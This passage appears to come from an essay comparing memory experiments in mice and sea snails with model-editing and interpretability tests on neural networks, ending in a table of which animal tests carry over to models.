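Zeroing a neuron in a model matches killing a brain cell, and injecting a neuron's activation at a placeholder resembles switching cells on with light. A ROME edit resembles neither, because it leaves every neuron in the layer working and changes what their combined activity produces. Results from engram cells therefore give it little support.

Experiments on synapses are closer. In some of the most thorough, Cardozo and colleagues trained mice to fear a chamber, then made the tagged amygdala cells produce an altered protein that weakens synapses. The mice still remembered the chamber four hours after training, before the protein had built up, but a week later they froze much less. The normal protein did not have this effect, nor did the altered protein in cells tagged in a different chamber. The cells' general excitability had not changed.

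The researchers also created a memory. They showed mice a chamber on one day and gave them shocks in a second chamber on another, so the mice learned no connection between the first chamber and the shocks. They tagged the cells active each time. Rapid pulses of light, known to strengthen synapses, then made the mice fear the first chamber but not a third one. The pulses had this effect only if the researchers had tagged both sets of cells, and slow pulses reversed it. This experiment comes nearer to mimicry at the level of synapses than the 2014 experiment with the light signal, because these mice had never learned the association.

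Even here the researchers selected cells rather than individual synapses, so the altered protein could affect any excitatory synapse on a tagged neuron. In a model, halving all the input weights of a ReLU neuron without a bias halves its activation, which is the same as partly ablating it. *Bridging neurobiological mechanisms and translational applications in cognitive science* describes one new method, dual-eGRASP, that labels the synapses between chosen groups of cells, but labeling synapses is still far from setting each one to a chosen strength.

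### Which tests carry over

Models are much more practical to experiment on than brains, because a researcher can change one matrix, measure the effect on thousands of prompts, restore the original exactly and try the next. According to Salehjahromi and colleagues, researchers have made a lasting, targeted change to one association in models, only partly in rodents, and not in humans or monkeys. They also list things nobody can do in any of these systems, such as delete one association without affecting related ones.

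A thousand runs on one set of weights still test only one subject. They don't show whether a result holds for other models, and researchers have already found that recall differs between model families.

| Test in animals | Nearest test in a model | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Silence or kill tagged cells, with other cells as a control | Ablate neurons, with other neurons of similar general importance as a control | Yes, and it has the same trouble telling storage from access |
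| Activate cells without the natural cue | Inject activations where the prompt names no landmark | Yes, with activations kept within their normal range |
| Tag cells during learning | Compare weights saved before and after learning | Only in this changed form |
| Weaken or strengthen particular synapses | Edit a direction in a weight matrix | Only if the result doesn't depend on how the weights are arranged or scaled |
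| Stop new memories from settling with a drug | Freeze chosen weights during training | Only while the model is still learning |
| Alter a memory while the animal recalls it | None while the weights are fixed | No |

Neuroscientists could also borrow some of the most useful methods from model editing. Salehjahromi and colleagues suggest judging a change to an animal's memory the way editing researchers judge a change to a model. After teaching a mouse that a feared chamber is now safe, researchers would test the mouse in similar chambers, check that unrelated fears remain, and see whether the old fear returns under stress. They add that a result in a model can suggest what to look for in a brain but is not evidence about the brain.

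The transplant test has no equivalent in mammals because it needs two subjects that are identical except for one fact and a way to copy chosen connections from one to the other. The RNA injections in sea snails moved material between animals, but the snails were not copies of each other.
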